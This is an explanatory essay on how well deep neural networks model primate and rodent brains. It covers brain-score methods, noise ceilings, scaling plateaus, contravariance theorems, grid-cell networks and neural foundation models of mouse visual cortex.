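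The team then generated thousands of small convolutional networks that differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers. Among about 2,000 networks with random settings, those that sorted the objects better also tended to predict IT better (r = 0.55). The correlation was stronger (r = 0.78) among another 2,000 with settings optimised for sorting. The best of these predicted IT as well as networks optimised to predict IT directly.

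So the team built a larger network purely for recognition, using different objects and backgrounds from those in the test. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4. The team used neural data only to fit the final linear map.

The V4 figure is more informative than the IT figure. A network might predict IT only because both separate cats from chairs, but V4 neurons show little preference for categories. Yamins and colleagues tested this explanation with a hypothetical model that identified every category perfectly. It explained some of the variance in IT, though significantly less than the network did, and almost none in V4. The network therefore matched the monkeys in more than its answers. This kind of evidence would help tell the two adding machines apart. The network still left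 about half of the explainable variance unexplained.

Later work found that the method was better at telling deep networks from older models than from each other. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared networks of different designs with human visual cortex and found that, once trained and fitted, they all predicted its activity equally well. Their shared structure, many layers of filters that each cover a small patch of the image, seemed to matter more than their differences.

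*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to language by comparing 43 language models with three sets of human recordings: fMRI from people reading short passages, recordings from electrodes on the brains of people reading sentences word by word, and fMRI from people listening to five-minute stories. The best model overall was GPT2-xl, a 2019 forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It reached close to 100% of the noise ceiling on both sets of reading data.

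"Close to 100%" sounds like a solved problem, but the ceilings were very low. Recordings from monkey IT can have a ceiling of 0.82.

| Recordings | Noise ceiling | GPT2-xl, share of ceiling | Approximate share of all recorded variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages (fMRI) | 0.32 | close to 100% | 10% |
| Reading sentences (electrodes) | 0.17 | close to 100% | 3% |
| Listening to stories (fMRI) | 0.20 | 32% | 0.4% |

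The last column shows the square of the correlation that each score implies. A low ceiling is the fault of the data, not the model, but it is easier to reach because noise hides most of what the brain was doing. The result for stories is also worse than it looks, because Schrimpf and colleagues report ratios of correlations, and 32% by that measure is only about 10% of the explainable variance.

Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores (r = 0.44), while performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised to predict upcoming words. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation, in which predicting words is simply a good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes.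 The brain could have acquired those features in some other way.

A result from an untrained network complicates both accounts. With random weights, before any training, GPT2-xl averaged about 51% of the ceiling. Giving each word a random set of numbers, as many as GPT2-xl has units, scored below 15%, so the network's size does not explain its score. Schrimpf and colleagues speculate that the architecture helps by combining each word with the words around it, over both short and long stretches of text. An untrained network has not learned any language, so much of a respectable brain score can evidently come from something simpler than knowledge of a language.

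### Images designed to drive neurons

Predicting responses to more photographs of the same sort is a fairly easy test. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* describes a harder one, which Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo published in *Science* in 2019. They started with a network that had learned to recognise objects from more than a million labelled images, and fitted maps from its units to sites in macaque V4. Then they used the network to design new images. The procedure resembles training, but the weights stay fixed and each step changes the pixels to raise the predicted response of a chosen neuron.

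When the monkeys saw the finished images, which look like abstract textures, the chosen neurons fired about 40% more on average than they did for natural images. The researchers also tried to activate one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet. This is harder, because neighbouring neurons often respond to the same part of the image, but it worked for most of the neurons they tested.

This is better evidence than a high score on held-back photographs, because the designed images were unlike anything used to fit the maps. A network that had only learned what tends to occur together in photographs would probably have failed on them. This kind of control also gave experimenters a practical tool, and DiCarlo said that "whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". But neither this control nor a high score shows that the network computes the response as the brain does.

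### What happened as AI improved

The 2014 result suggested that as engineers made networks better at recognition, they would also improve neuroscientists' models of IT without meaning to, and for some years they did. Neuroscientists can follow the trend on Brain-Score, an online leaderboard that tests any submitted network against private data from dozens of experiments on brains and behaviour.

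*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) plotted Brain-Score results for IT against accuracy on ImageNet. The fit improved with accuracy until networks labelled about 70% of the photographs correctly. The best networks at that level explained roughly half of the neural variance, hardly more than networks had explained in 2014 on the same monkey recordings. Networks with higher accuracy fitted IT less well, a decline also reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023).

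Leaderboard submissions vary widely, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks from a public library that spans a decade of computer vision. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. EVA-02, one of the four, dates from 2023 and fitted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were both associated with a better fit. Among the more accurate ones, nothing the researchers examined was associated with a better fit, including size, architecture and training data.

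A plot like this is bound to show some decline, because any network more accurate than the best-fitting one fits less well by definition. The comparison of EVA-02 with MobileNetV3 is more convincing, since it shows that four years of engineering had not improved the fit.

A third dataset suggests a reason. Linsley and colleagues had people highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered for recognising the object, and calculated which pixels most affected each network's decision. As networks became more accurate, these pixels at first matched the highlighted parts more closely, but the match dropped steeply among the most accurate networks. Those networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and watermarks, which are useful clues for labelling photographs from the internet. When the researchers trained networks to recognise objects from the same regions that people use, the fit to IT improved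 significantly. So the divergence seems to come from what engineers reward rather than from anything inherent in deep networks.

Networks in a public library differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences affect their fit to the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, instead trained more than 600 networks from scratch and systematically varied their size and training data. As they scaled up, the fit to the brain levelled off, while the match with people's behaviour in recognising objects kept improving. Skeptics who speak of functional equivalents would expect scaling to make networks answer more like people without making them more like the brain inside.

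The plateau is not peculiar to one kind of recording. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested the networks on eight datasets, which included electrode recordings from monkeys and fMRI from people, as well as EEG and MEG, which measure the brain's electrical and magnetic fields from outside the head. For each dataset they fitted a curve:

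S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

S is the brain score and X is the amount of training data, computing power or network size. The other letters are constants. As X grows, the part subtracted from E shrinks towards zero, so S levels off at E. If α were 0.3, then at large scales each tenfold increase in X would halve the remaining gap between S and E. The scores levelled off on all eight datasets, and extra training images helped more than bigger networks.

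Architecture mattered mainly when training data were scarce. CORnet-S, a network with brain-inspired feedback loops, scored well after very little training, while transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) lagged behind. With enough data, the gap closed and transformers could overtake it. This somewhat weakens the hope of raising brain scores by building in more anatomy, though anatomy may give an animal what a network gets from training on a vast number of photographs.

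Linsley and colleagues report a decline in how well networks predict brain activity, while Gokce and colleagues report a plateau, partly because they analyzed the networks differently. Linsley and colleagues ordered networks by accuracy and drew their trend through the best-fitting ones. Gokce and colleagues ordered them by training resources and fitted a curve that can level off but cannot fall. In either case, neuroscientists can no longer expect advances in computer vision alone to give them better models of visual cortex.

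More brain data raised scores most in the 2026 study. Each doubling of the number of recorded responses used to fit the map added a roughly constant amount to the score. Training the networks themselves on brain recordings also helped, but moderately. A network's brain score therefore depends partly on how much data is used to fit the map, and can rise while the network stays the same. Some of the apparent limit on networks may come from how well researchers can fit the map with the recordings they have.

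### The case for controlled experiments

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers and colleagues, 2022) argues that there is a more basic problem than a plateau. It criticises ranking models by how well they predict responses to large collections of photographs, because features in photographs tend to occur together. Bananas are curved, but they are also yellow and smooth, so a network that relies on colour could predict the response of a neuron that responds to shape, and the score wouldn't show which feature was responsible. Psychologists deal with this problem by changing one feature and holding the others fixed. The paper argues that when networks are tested in experiments of this kind, they account for almost nothing that psychologists have discovered about human vision.

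One of their examples comes from Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who in 2019 made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% matched the shape for people, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet.

In 2020, Nicholas Baker and colleagues retrained several well-known networks to tell circles from squares, then tested them on large squares made of small curved segments and large circles made of small corners. People still easily recognize a square made of curves as a square. The networks tended to call it a circle, because they relied on the local pieces of the outline and not on how the pieces were arranged.

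The journal printed the paper together with replies. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues wanted to turn such experiments into benchmarks and test every model on them. They also objected that many of the rival theories in psychology cannot take an image as input, so those theories can't be tested the same way. Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so a failure by ResNet-50 counts against that model but not against the whole approach.

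The experiment on shape and texture provides good evidence for Golan's point. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in randomly chosen artistic styles, so that texture no longer identified the object. With this training, the same architecture went by shape 81% of the time. Still, Bowers and colleagues seem right about the method. Years of brain scores had not revealed the reliance on texture, but a controlled experiment revealed it and suggested the remedy.

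### Stricter tests

Three studies from 2026 made different parts of the method more rigorous. Maier and colleagues worked out mathematically how the common estimates of the noise ceiling behave, then checked the results on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling. The split-half estimate is accurate if a stimulus evokes the same underlying response every time, although it tends to be too high when the signal is weak and there are few stimuli. It is too low if the response changes between showings, for instance because a picture has become familiar, or if the "repetitions" come from different people.

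Schrimpf and colleagues had estimated the ceiling for their language data differently. They predicted one person's responses from other people's recordings, repeated this with larger and larger groups, and extrapolated to an infinitely large group. In the simulations, this estimate settled well below the true ceiling, because each extra person adds many recording sites, which means fitting many more weights from a limited recording. A ceiling that is too low makes scores too high, which may be why researchers often find networks scoring above 100% by this method.

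Maier and colleagues recommend that anyone with only a lower bound on the ceiling report a range from the raw score to the normalised one. For GPT2-xl and passage reading, that range would be about 0.32 to 1, which is too wide to tell whether the model captures nearly everything reproducible in the response or only a modest part of it. But Maier and colleagues did not test language data, so nobody knows how far the original ceiling was from the true one.

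Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, asked whether language models' raw scores for predicting brain activity mean anything. Brain signals and many language-model features both change slowly during continuous speech, so they can easily correlate by chance. One control shifts the model's features in time, which keeps them smooth but misaligns them with the words. If the shifted features predict brain activity equally well, the original score didn't depend on the words. Jia used this control and several others, such as random features and shuffled word order, on three sets of recordings from people listening to speech. The language models beat a baseline of simple nuisance variables in 196 of 414 comparisons, but they never beat both the baseline and the best control.

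This result is weak evidence about language models. The model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, so most comparisons had no successful prediction for the controls to explain away. A single dataset supplied 378 of the comparisons. Jia showed that the analysis could detect the timing of words, the loudness of speech and an artificially planted signal, but that is a weaker test than reproducing the positive results other groups have reported. The study is a good reason to run such controls on those results, and Jia does not present it as a verdict on all language models.

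*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) applied the NeuroAI Turing Test, which Feather and colleagues proposed in 2025, to 47 vision networks. A network passes if it resembles a brain as closely as one brain resembles another. The comparison used fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos.

When scored by linear prediction, the best networks equalled or beat the brain-to-brain score in almost every visual region. In most regions, several very different networks were effectively tied for first. The leading group included networks trained to match pictures with captions, fill in missing parts of videos, or work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

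Passing this form of the test is less impressive than it sounds, because the network has to beat a noisy recording of one person's brain, while its own activity contains no measurement noise. When Höfling and colleagues instead used the average of the other nine people, much of the noise cancelled out and the standard was substantially higher.

They then added their own test, measuring how well the activity of one region in one person matched every visual region in another person. Activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, should match another person's V1 closely and more distant stages of processing less well. Every region had a characteristic profile of matches, and these profiles were very similar from person to person. If a network's layer really resembles V1, it should have V1's profile too.

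All the networks matched brains less closely than brains matched each other. V-JEPA 2, a family of video networks with the highest overall scores, did especially badly on this test, which ruled it out as a match for most brain regions. The main version of the test used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether pairs of videos that evoke similar activity in the network also evoke similar activity in the brain. This analysis doesn't fit a map between the two, so fitting can't explain the failure.

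With a linear map, V-JEPA 2 had predicted V1 and higher visual areas about equally well. A good model of V1 should predict V1 better, because neurons respond to more complex features at each successive stage. The map could probably fit each region by drawing on different parts of a very rich set of features. Simulations by Avitan and Golan support this explanation, as they traced their wrong identifications partly to the number of dimensions a network's features span after fitting and partly to how the fitted map changes which images have similar features.

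Höfling and colleagues conclude that an ordinary brain score may be enough to choose a network for predicting neural responses. Before calling that network a model of how visual cortex computes, they would also want matching profiles and experiments that test causes directly.

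## Whether hard tasks force networks and brains to the same solution

The argument from functional equivalence relies on many procedures giving the same output. In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins replied that this is true of easy tasks, but that fewer procedures work as tasks get harder. Few systems can succeed at a very hard task, so any two that do probably work in similar ways. They call this the contravariance principle, because the variety of solutions falls as difficulty rises. If they are right, engineers who push networks to match human abilities are also pushing them towards the brain's way of doing things, even if they don't intend to.

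To add twenty-digit numbers, the lookup-table machine would need 10⁴⁰ entries, which no machine could hold, whereas the column machine would only need more columns. Requiring longer sums therefore rules out the table, but the column method isn't the only one left, since a machine could also convert the numbers to binary, add them and convert the result back.

Biologists call a similar pattern convergent evolution. Dolphins descend from land animals, but their fins have much the same shape as those of fish because few shapes work well for swimming fast. In Cao and Yamins's view, training and evolution are both forms of optimisation, and networks resemble visual cortex because both were optimised to solve the same hard problem.

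The informal version of the principle doesn't establish that solutions to harder tasks are more alike. If every system that solves task A also solves task B, then A is at least as hard as B, and the solutions to A are a subset of the solutions to B. But a smaller set is not necessarily more uniform. The harder task might rule out every intermediate solution and leave two that have little in common. The similarity of the remaining solutions has to be proved separately, and Yamins has since helped to prove it for certain kinds of network.

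### Weak and strong alignment

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, compare two networks, A and B, built from the usual layers of weighted sums followed by a nonlinear function. That function is either ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, or softplus, a smoothed ReLU equal to log(1 + eᵗ) for a sum t. For an input x, z(x) is the list of weighted sums in a layer before the nonlinear function.

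The two layers are weakly aligned if a single affine map, meaning weighted sums plus constants, turns A's activity into B's for every input:

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

where T is a matrix that discards no information. A perfect brain score from a linear map would be evidence of roughly this.

They are strongly aligned if the individual units match. Each unit j in A then has its own partner π(j) in B, and the two differ only by a constant factor:

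z_B,π(j)(x) = α_j z_A,j(x)

For ReLU the factor α_j can be any number except zero, and for softplus it has to be 1.

Weak alignment does not normally imply strong alignment. Suppose A's layer has two units with activities z₁ and z₂, and B's has two with activities z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Either pair determines the other, so the layers are weakly aligned, but no unit in B is a multiple of a unit in A.

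The difference matters because of the nonlinearity. After ReLU, A's responses bend where z₁ or z₂ crosses zero, while B's bend where z₁ = −z₂ or z₁ = z₂. An affine map can stretch and mix responses but cannot move a bend. If these bends affect the next layer, the two networks are no longer weakly aligned there. So, by the weak-strong theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers and the task uses the units in between, the units in the earlier layer must match one to one.

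A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs take it to both sides of its threshold and the next layer gives its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi then measure the difficulty of a task by m_ℓ(ε), the smallest number of used units in layer ℓ with which any network of the given design can bring the loss down to ε. If A reaches that loss and has d_ℓ units in the layer, then

share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m_ℓ(ε) / d_ℓ

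With 1,000 units and a task that needs 600 of them, at least 60% would match. A harder task needs more units (a larger m_ℓ), which raises the guaranteed share. An approximate version of the result covers networks that are only nearly aligned. As the errors in weak alignment shrink to zero, every unit the task requires eventually has a close match.

This theorem takes for granted that the networks are weakly aligned at both layers, which is much of what needs explaining. The zippering theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer compared, s. It also assumes that every earlier layer is minimal, which roughly means that each unit has an effect that the others in its layer neither duplicate nor cancel. The units in layer s − 1 must then match. Matching units are also weakly aligned, so the same reasoning applies to layer s − 2, and so on upstream:

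z_B,s = T z_A,s + a ⟹ z_B,r,π(j) = α_j z_A,r,j for every unit j in every earlier layer r compared

Exceptions exist, but they occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. The name comes from an observation by Imran Thobani and colleagues, who trained similar networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The networks were close to linearly aligned before each nonlinearity, diverged after it, and converged again at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with key steps in the proof, including the definition of minimality for softplus networks, so an AI system has already contributed to the theory of how AI relates to brains.

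Real networks never agree exactly at the last layer, and a small disagreement there may correspond to a larger one upstream. Let e be the error at layer s, and let L_ℓ limit how much the error can grow in going back from layer ℓ + 1 to layer ℓ. If e is small enough, the share of units in layer r that match with accuracy θ or better is at least

1 − e² (L_r × … × L_{s−1})² / ((1 − θ)² d_r)

With invented values of e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, 100 units per layer and L = 2 throughout, the formula guarantees that at least 84% of units match two layers upstream and 36% match three layers upstream, but it guarantees nothing four layers upstream. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for real architectures, so nobody knows how far upstream the guarantee reaches in practice.

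### What minimality does

A small example shows why the theorem needs minimality. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has to output |x|, the absolute value of x, for every real number x. It has no skip connection, so x can reach the output only through the units. Two units are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Two ReLU units can compute |x| in only one way, apart from swapping their order or rescaling them (ReLU(2x)/2 equals ReLU(x)). A ReLU unit is flat on one side of its threshold and sloped on the other. The output must slope at both ends of the line, so one unit must slope on the left and the other on the right. Each unit also bends the output at its threshold, and |x| bends only at zero, so both thresholds must be zero.

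A third unit removes the uniqueness:

|x| = 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1

For x = 3 this gives 6 − 2 + 0 − 1 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 − 0 + 4 − 1 = 3. The bends from the two units with thresholds at 1 cancel, so together these units contribute only the straight line 1 − x. Neither has a counterpart in the two-unit network, and that network's ReLU(−x) has no counterpart here. Any other number would work in place of 1, so there are infinitely many three-unit solutions, and no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

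Yamins and Nayebi's definition of minimality is stricter than "as few units as possible". It also rules out networks in which two units have exactly opposite inputs, because such pairs can cancel. This excludes even the two-unit network above, so the example is not an instance of the theorem, though it does show how spare units can affect a solution.

The range of inputs matters too. If x never falls below −1, then 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1 also equals |x|, with only two units. Widening the range to include inputs below −1 rules this solution out, which is a small example of the contravariance principle.

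### Whether the assumptions hold for brains

Yamins and Nayebi expect m_ℓ/d_ℓ to be moderate or high in real networks. They point out that the layers of vision networks are narrow compared with the variety of images they handle, and that language models keep improving as they grow, so the added units seem to contribute. But m_ℓ is the number of units a task requires, and a network can use more than that. In the last example, all three units contribute to the output, although two would be enough. The ratio is therefore an open empirical question, and Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring it by narrowing or pruning layers until performance drops.

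They speculate that evolution favours minimality in brains because it saves energy. That may be so, but an animal also has to keep functioning when cells die, which is a reason to have spares. Exact copies would not violate minimality, because the theorem counts a unit and its copies once, but groups of cells whose effects partly cancel would.

The zippering theorem also requires more than success at the same task, because the networks' last layers have to agree, up to an affine map, on every input. Two networks can label every photograph correctly and still give different scores for how much a particular cat looks like a dog. Networks and people differ even more. Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks rely on backgrounds and watermarks, so they are solving a different problem from the one people solve, even if engineers call both "object recognition". Monkeys' visual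 systems also did not evolve to sort photographs into a thousand categories.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that networks trained on different tasks, some with images and others with text, have partly similar representations. They suggested that this is because images and text describe the same world. Yamins and Nayebi consider this alignment much weaker than the one they expect between solutions to a single hard task.

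It is also unclear how far the theorems apply beyond the networks they describe. Yamins and Nayebi extend them to transformers, where units should match in the attention and feedforward parts but not in the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. They argue that recurrent networks and other nonlinearities should behave similarly. The central idea, that an affine map cannot undo a nonlinearity, does not depend on what the units are made of. But it takes several layers of artificial units to imitate one biological neuron, so a single neuron may not be the right counterpart of a single unit. A proof about one family of networks also cannot show that the brain belongs to that family. Multiple realisability still applies here, because the theorems narrow the choice of procedure only among systems that are already built alike.

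The experimental evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 Ann Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, on tasks of varying difficulty. On harder tasks, separate training runs produced more similar patterns of activity but less similar weights. This was close to a direct test of the contravariance principle among artificial networks, and the results supported it.

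Yamins and Nayebi predict that, among networks that perform well, linear mapping tracks behaviour better than representational similarity analysis does, but Yiqing Bo and colleagues had already reported the opposite in 2024. Yamins and Nayebi attribute that result to the many networks in the comparison that had random weights and performed poorly, to which their theory does not apply. This explanation is reasonable, but confirming it would require repeating the comparison with networks that perform well.

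Höfling and colleagues found that networks with excellent brain scores fail to reproduce the profile of the region they supposedly match, which is harder to reconcile with convergence. Yamins and Nayebi give a partial answer, which is that representational similarity analysis is sensitive to how many copies of each unit a system contains, so two systems with the same set of units can look different. But different numbers of copies would not explain why a linear map from V-JEPA 2 fitted V1 no better than later visual areas.

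### Grid cells

Navigation is a sharper test, because neuroscientists know a good deal about both the task and the brain's solution. In 2005 researchers reported grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex of rats, a region that feeds into the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires whenever the animal is at any of a set of points that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. A rodent's grid cells are grouped into a handful of modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

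Grid cells support path integration, keeping track of your position by adding up your own movements. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence. In the most precise experiment, researchers removed one type of receptor from the brain region that contains grid cells. This disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration.

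The lattice makes it easy to keep track of position. If you know which cell in a module is active and which way the animal steps, you know which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is in the room. A module's activity is the same at places a whole lattice spacing apart, so it takes several modules with different spacings to tell those places apart.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that grid-like units had emerged in "a generic network trained to path integrate". *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) offered a mathematical explanation of why such patterns form. Their longer 2022 version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, reported that networks trained to path integrate develop hexagonal grid cells if their activity cannot be negative. This looked like a very impressive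 case of convergence, because the same odd solution had appeared in a rat and in a network that was given no information about lattices.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often networks trained to path integrate develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, nonlinearity, training algorithm and form of the answer. Each network received its starting point and its velocity over time, and had to report its position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. An error below 10 centimetres counted as success. The test for grid cells was lenient, since a network passed if even one unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of grid-like activity. The search also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. Most of the networks learned to path integrate, but few developed grid-like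 units.

Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on the form of the output they were trained to produce. Grid cells appeared when each output unit's target was a bump of activity around one place, surrounded by a trough, and then only for some versions of that shape. They did not appear when networks reported coordinates, or when each output unit responded to one place with a simple bump, roughly like a place cell in the hippocampus. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the earlier papers described one formula for the bump-and-trough shape while their code used another, and that the published formula produced no grid cells. When they searched the range of these shapes favoured by theory, one run in 1,086 did better than the formula in the code, and two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds failed.

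The theory of Sorscher and colleagues explains why the trough matters. In simplified form, training makes a unit's pattern of activity across the floor, g, change according to

dg/dt = Σg − λg

where Σ records how similar the targets are at each pair of locations and λ is a constant. The patterns that grow independently are waves, and the fastest-growing one has the wavelength at which the targets vary most strongly. For a simple bump that wavelength is infinite, which means no pattern at all. For a bump with a trough it can be finite, and the width of the bump sets it. If activity cannot be negative, three such waves at 60 degrees to one another tend to win together, and three waves at 60 degrees make a triangular lattice.

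No term in this equation refers to movement. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues emphasize this in their critique, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). They note that Sorscher and colleagues had themselves obtained grid-like units from a shallow network that received no velocity signal, which means the lattice came largely from the targets.

Sorscher and colleagues replied to the original criticism in November 2022. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, they treated it as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and said their theory already accounted for the failures. They also argued that grids survive changes in the width of the bump, and that simple bumps can produce lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that the reply had varied the width only between 11 and 13 centimetres, and that between 8 and 20 centimetres grids appeared at some widths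 but not others, even in networks of 4,096 units. The lattices from simple bumps were square and came from a different architecture, in which training randomly silenced half the units at each step. When fewer units were silenced, the lattices disappeared, but the network path integrated just as well.

Dorrell and Whittington think that sensitivity to settings is not fatal, since the brain could have the right ones. They are more troubled that real place cells lack the trough. They also find that path integration does contribute, which the critics' case leaves out. Without it, networks trained on the special targets produce lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, which no real module does. Adding path integration aligns the lattices. Efficiency alone would not align them, because cells with a shared lattice all fail to distinguish the same places.

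Even then the networks produce only one module. Dorrell and Whittington know of just two theories in which several modules emerge as the best solution, one of them their own. The other comes from Schaeffer's group, which in 2023 dropped the place-cell targets and trained networks to path integrate while keeping the codes for different places well separated, preserving short distances and limiting activity. Schaeffer's group had done the most to discredit the original claim, and this work is some of the best evidence for a modified one. Path integration alone allows many solutions, but also requiring a high-capacity code and biological limits narrows them to a few, including grid cells.

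That fits contravariance, but researchers arrived at these requirements already knowing what the answer looked like. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have predicted grid cells from path-integrating networks if experimenters had not already found the cells. They contrast this with older models with hand-designed connections, which correctly predicted that the relations between grid cells would stay the same across environments and behavioural states.

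Finding units in a network that fire like a rat's grid cells does not show that the network navigates as a rat does either. In the brain, as in the hand-designed models, cells tuned to both position and direction appear to push activity from one grid cell to the next as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington report that two groups examined trained networks of the standard recurrent design and found that units with striped firing patterns did the path integration instead. These networks split movement into two one-dimensional problems and could path integrate without their grid units, which arose because the training objective rewarded them.

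Brain scores would not have revealed this. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks trained on the bump-and-trough targets explain nearly as much of the activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex as recordings from other mice do. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such networks contain few grid cells, and that networks whose activity spans more dimensions tended to score higher. More dimensions give a linear map more signals to combine. These networks were therefore close to weakly aligned with the brain but lacked the corresponding units. This does not contradict the weak-strong theorem, which concerns successive layers in networks that the task tightly constrains, but it suggests that a network can path integrate around a small square room without meeting those conditions.

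### When to expect convergence

How much convergence to expect depends first on whether we compare the information a system represents or how its individual cells encode it. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of finding ripe apples in colour photographs. Any system that can do this must have some internal state that stands for round red objects, and it would be surprising if a brain did not. But that information can be spread over a large number of cells in many ways, and which one the brain uses depends on energy, cell numbers and evolutionary accident. They expect individual cells to match only where the demands of the task far outweigh these other factors.

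Early vision may be a case where networks and brains reach the same solution. Many neurons in V1 respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation at a particular place. Similar stripe detectors appear in the early layers of AlexNet, a network that engineers trained in 2012 only to label photographs. Yamins and Nayebi treat them as a leading example of convergence between individual units. Stripe detectors also emerge when the objective is to describe natural images with as few active cells as possible. Because such different objectives produce stripe detectors, the convergence is more dependable, but finding them in a network reveals little about which objective shaped the brain.

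It is reasonable to expect networks and brains to converge when a task covers a wide range of natural inputs, the network has little spare capacity, and it must produce the same outputs as the brain under similar limits. There is little reason to expect convergence when the task is narrow, when the network is much larger than the task requires, or when engineers reward answers that an animal would have no reason to give. More capable AI could fall into either group. Harder tasks need more units, but engineers usually use bigger networks for them, and the guarantee of convergence depends on how many units the task needs relative to how many the network has.

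Based on this principle, Yamins and Nayebi advise neuroscientists to study hard, natural tasks instead of stripped-down ones, because a simple task can be solved in ways that no brain uses. This advice is compatible with the call by Bowers et al. for controlled experiments that change one feature at a time, because the two apply at different stages. A researcher can train a network on the hardest natural task available and then test it on controlled images, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant.

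## Models trained on brain recordings and whether they explain anything

A brain foundation model learns directly from brain recordings, whereas a task-optimised network is trained on a hard task in the hope that it will arrive at the brain's solution. But a network fitted to brain activity should predict brain activity whether or not it works like a brain, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that it uses the brain's procedure than the same accuracy in a network trained on something else.

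### A shared core and separate readouts

An experimenter can usually record from the same neurons for only an hour or so, which is too little data to train a large network. Researchers therefore pool recordings from many animals or people. They divide the network into a core, which all the subjects share, and a readout for each recorded neuron or fMRI cube. In simplified form,

predicted response of neuron i = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

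where h is the list of features that the core computes from the stimulus, and the weights wᵢ and constant bᵢ belong to neuron i alone. This is the same weighted sum that produces a brain score, except that training also changes the core, using the prediction errors from every neuron in every subject.

To model a new animal, researchers freeze the core, show the animal some videos and fit only the parts specific to that animal. They can then run simulated ("in silico") experiments by feeding the network stimuli the animal never saw and reading off the predicted responses.

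The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* attributes this success to patterns of activity spread over many neurons. Animals that make the same movements or explore the same place share many of these patterns, and researchers can recover them from different samples of neurons. A core can therefore learn the patterns from some animals and use them to predict activity in others.

### A model of mouse visual cortex

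Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. Their work was part of MICrONS, a project that recorded the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. They used calcium imaging to record from about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice while the mice watched videos. Each mouse's head was fixed in place, but it could run on a treadmill. They trained the model's core on recordings from eight of the mice, which covered about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes.

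The network has four parts. The first uses eye tracking to compute how the screen looked from the mouse's position. The second turns running speed and pupil size into signals about the mouse's state. The third, the core, combines these inputs using a recurrent memory and convolutions over space and time. The fourth, the readout, gives each neuron a location in the visual field and 512 weights.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the noise ceiling. On recordings from an earlier study, their design scored 25–46% higher than the previous best model. To see what the shared core contributed, they compared models that used it with networks that learned everything from a single recording session.

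| Test | Network trained on one session | Network with the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Video needed to score above 0.65 on new natural videos | more than 60 minutes | less than 30 minutes |
| Video needed to score 0.55 on drifting striped patches | more than 60 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Median scores across recordings from the MICrONS mouse | 0.48–0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |

A score of 0.65 means that the model accounts for about 42% of the explainable variance (0.65 squared). Even a very good model of this kind therefore fails to predict much of a typical neuron's predictable activity.

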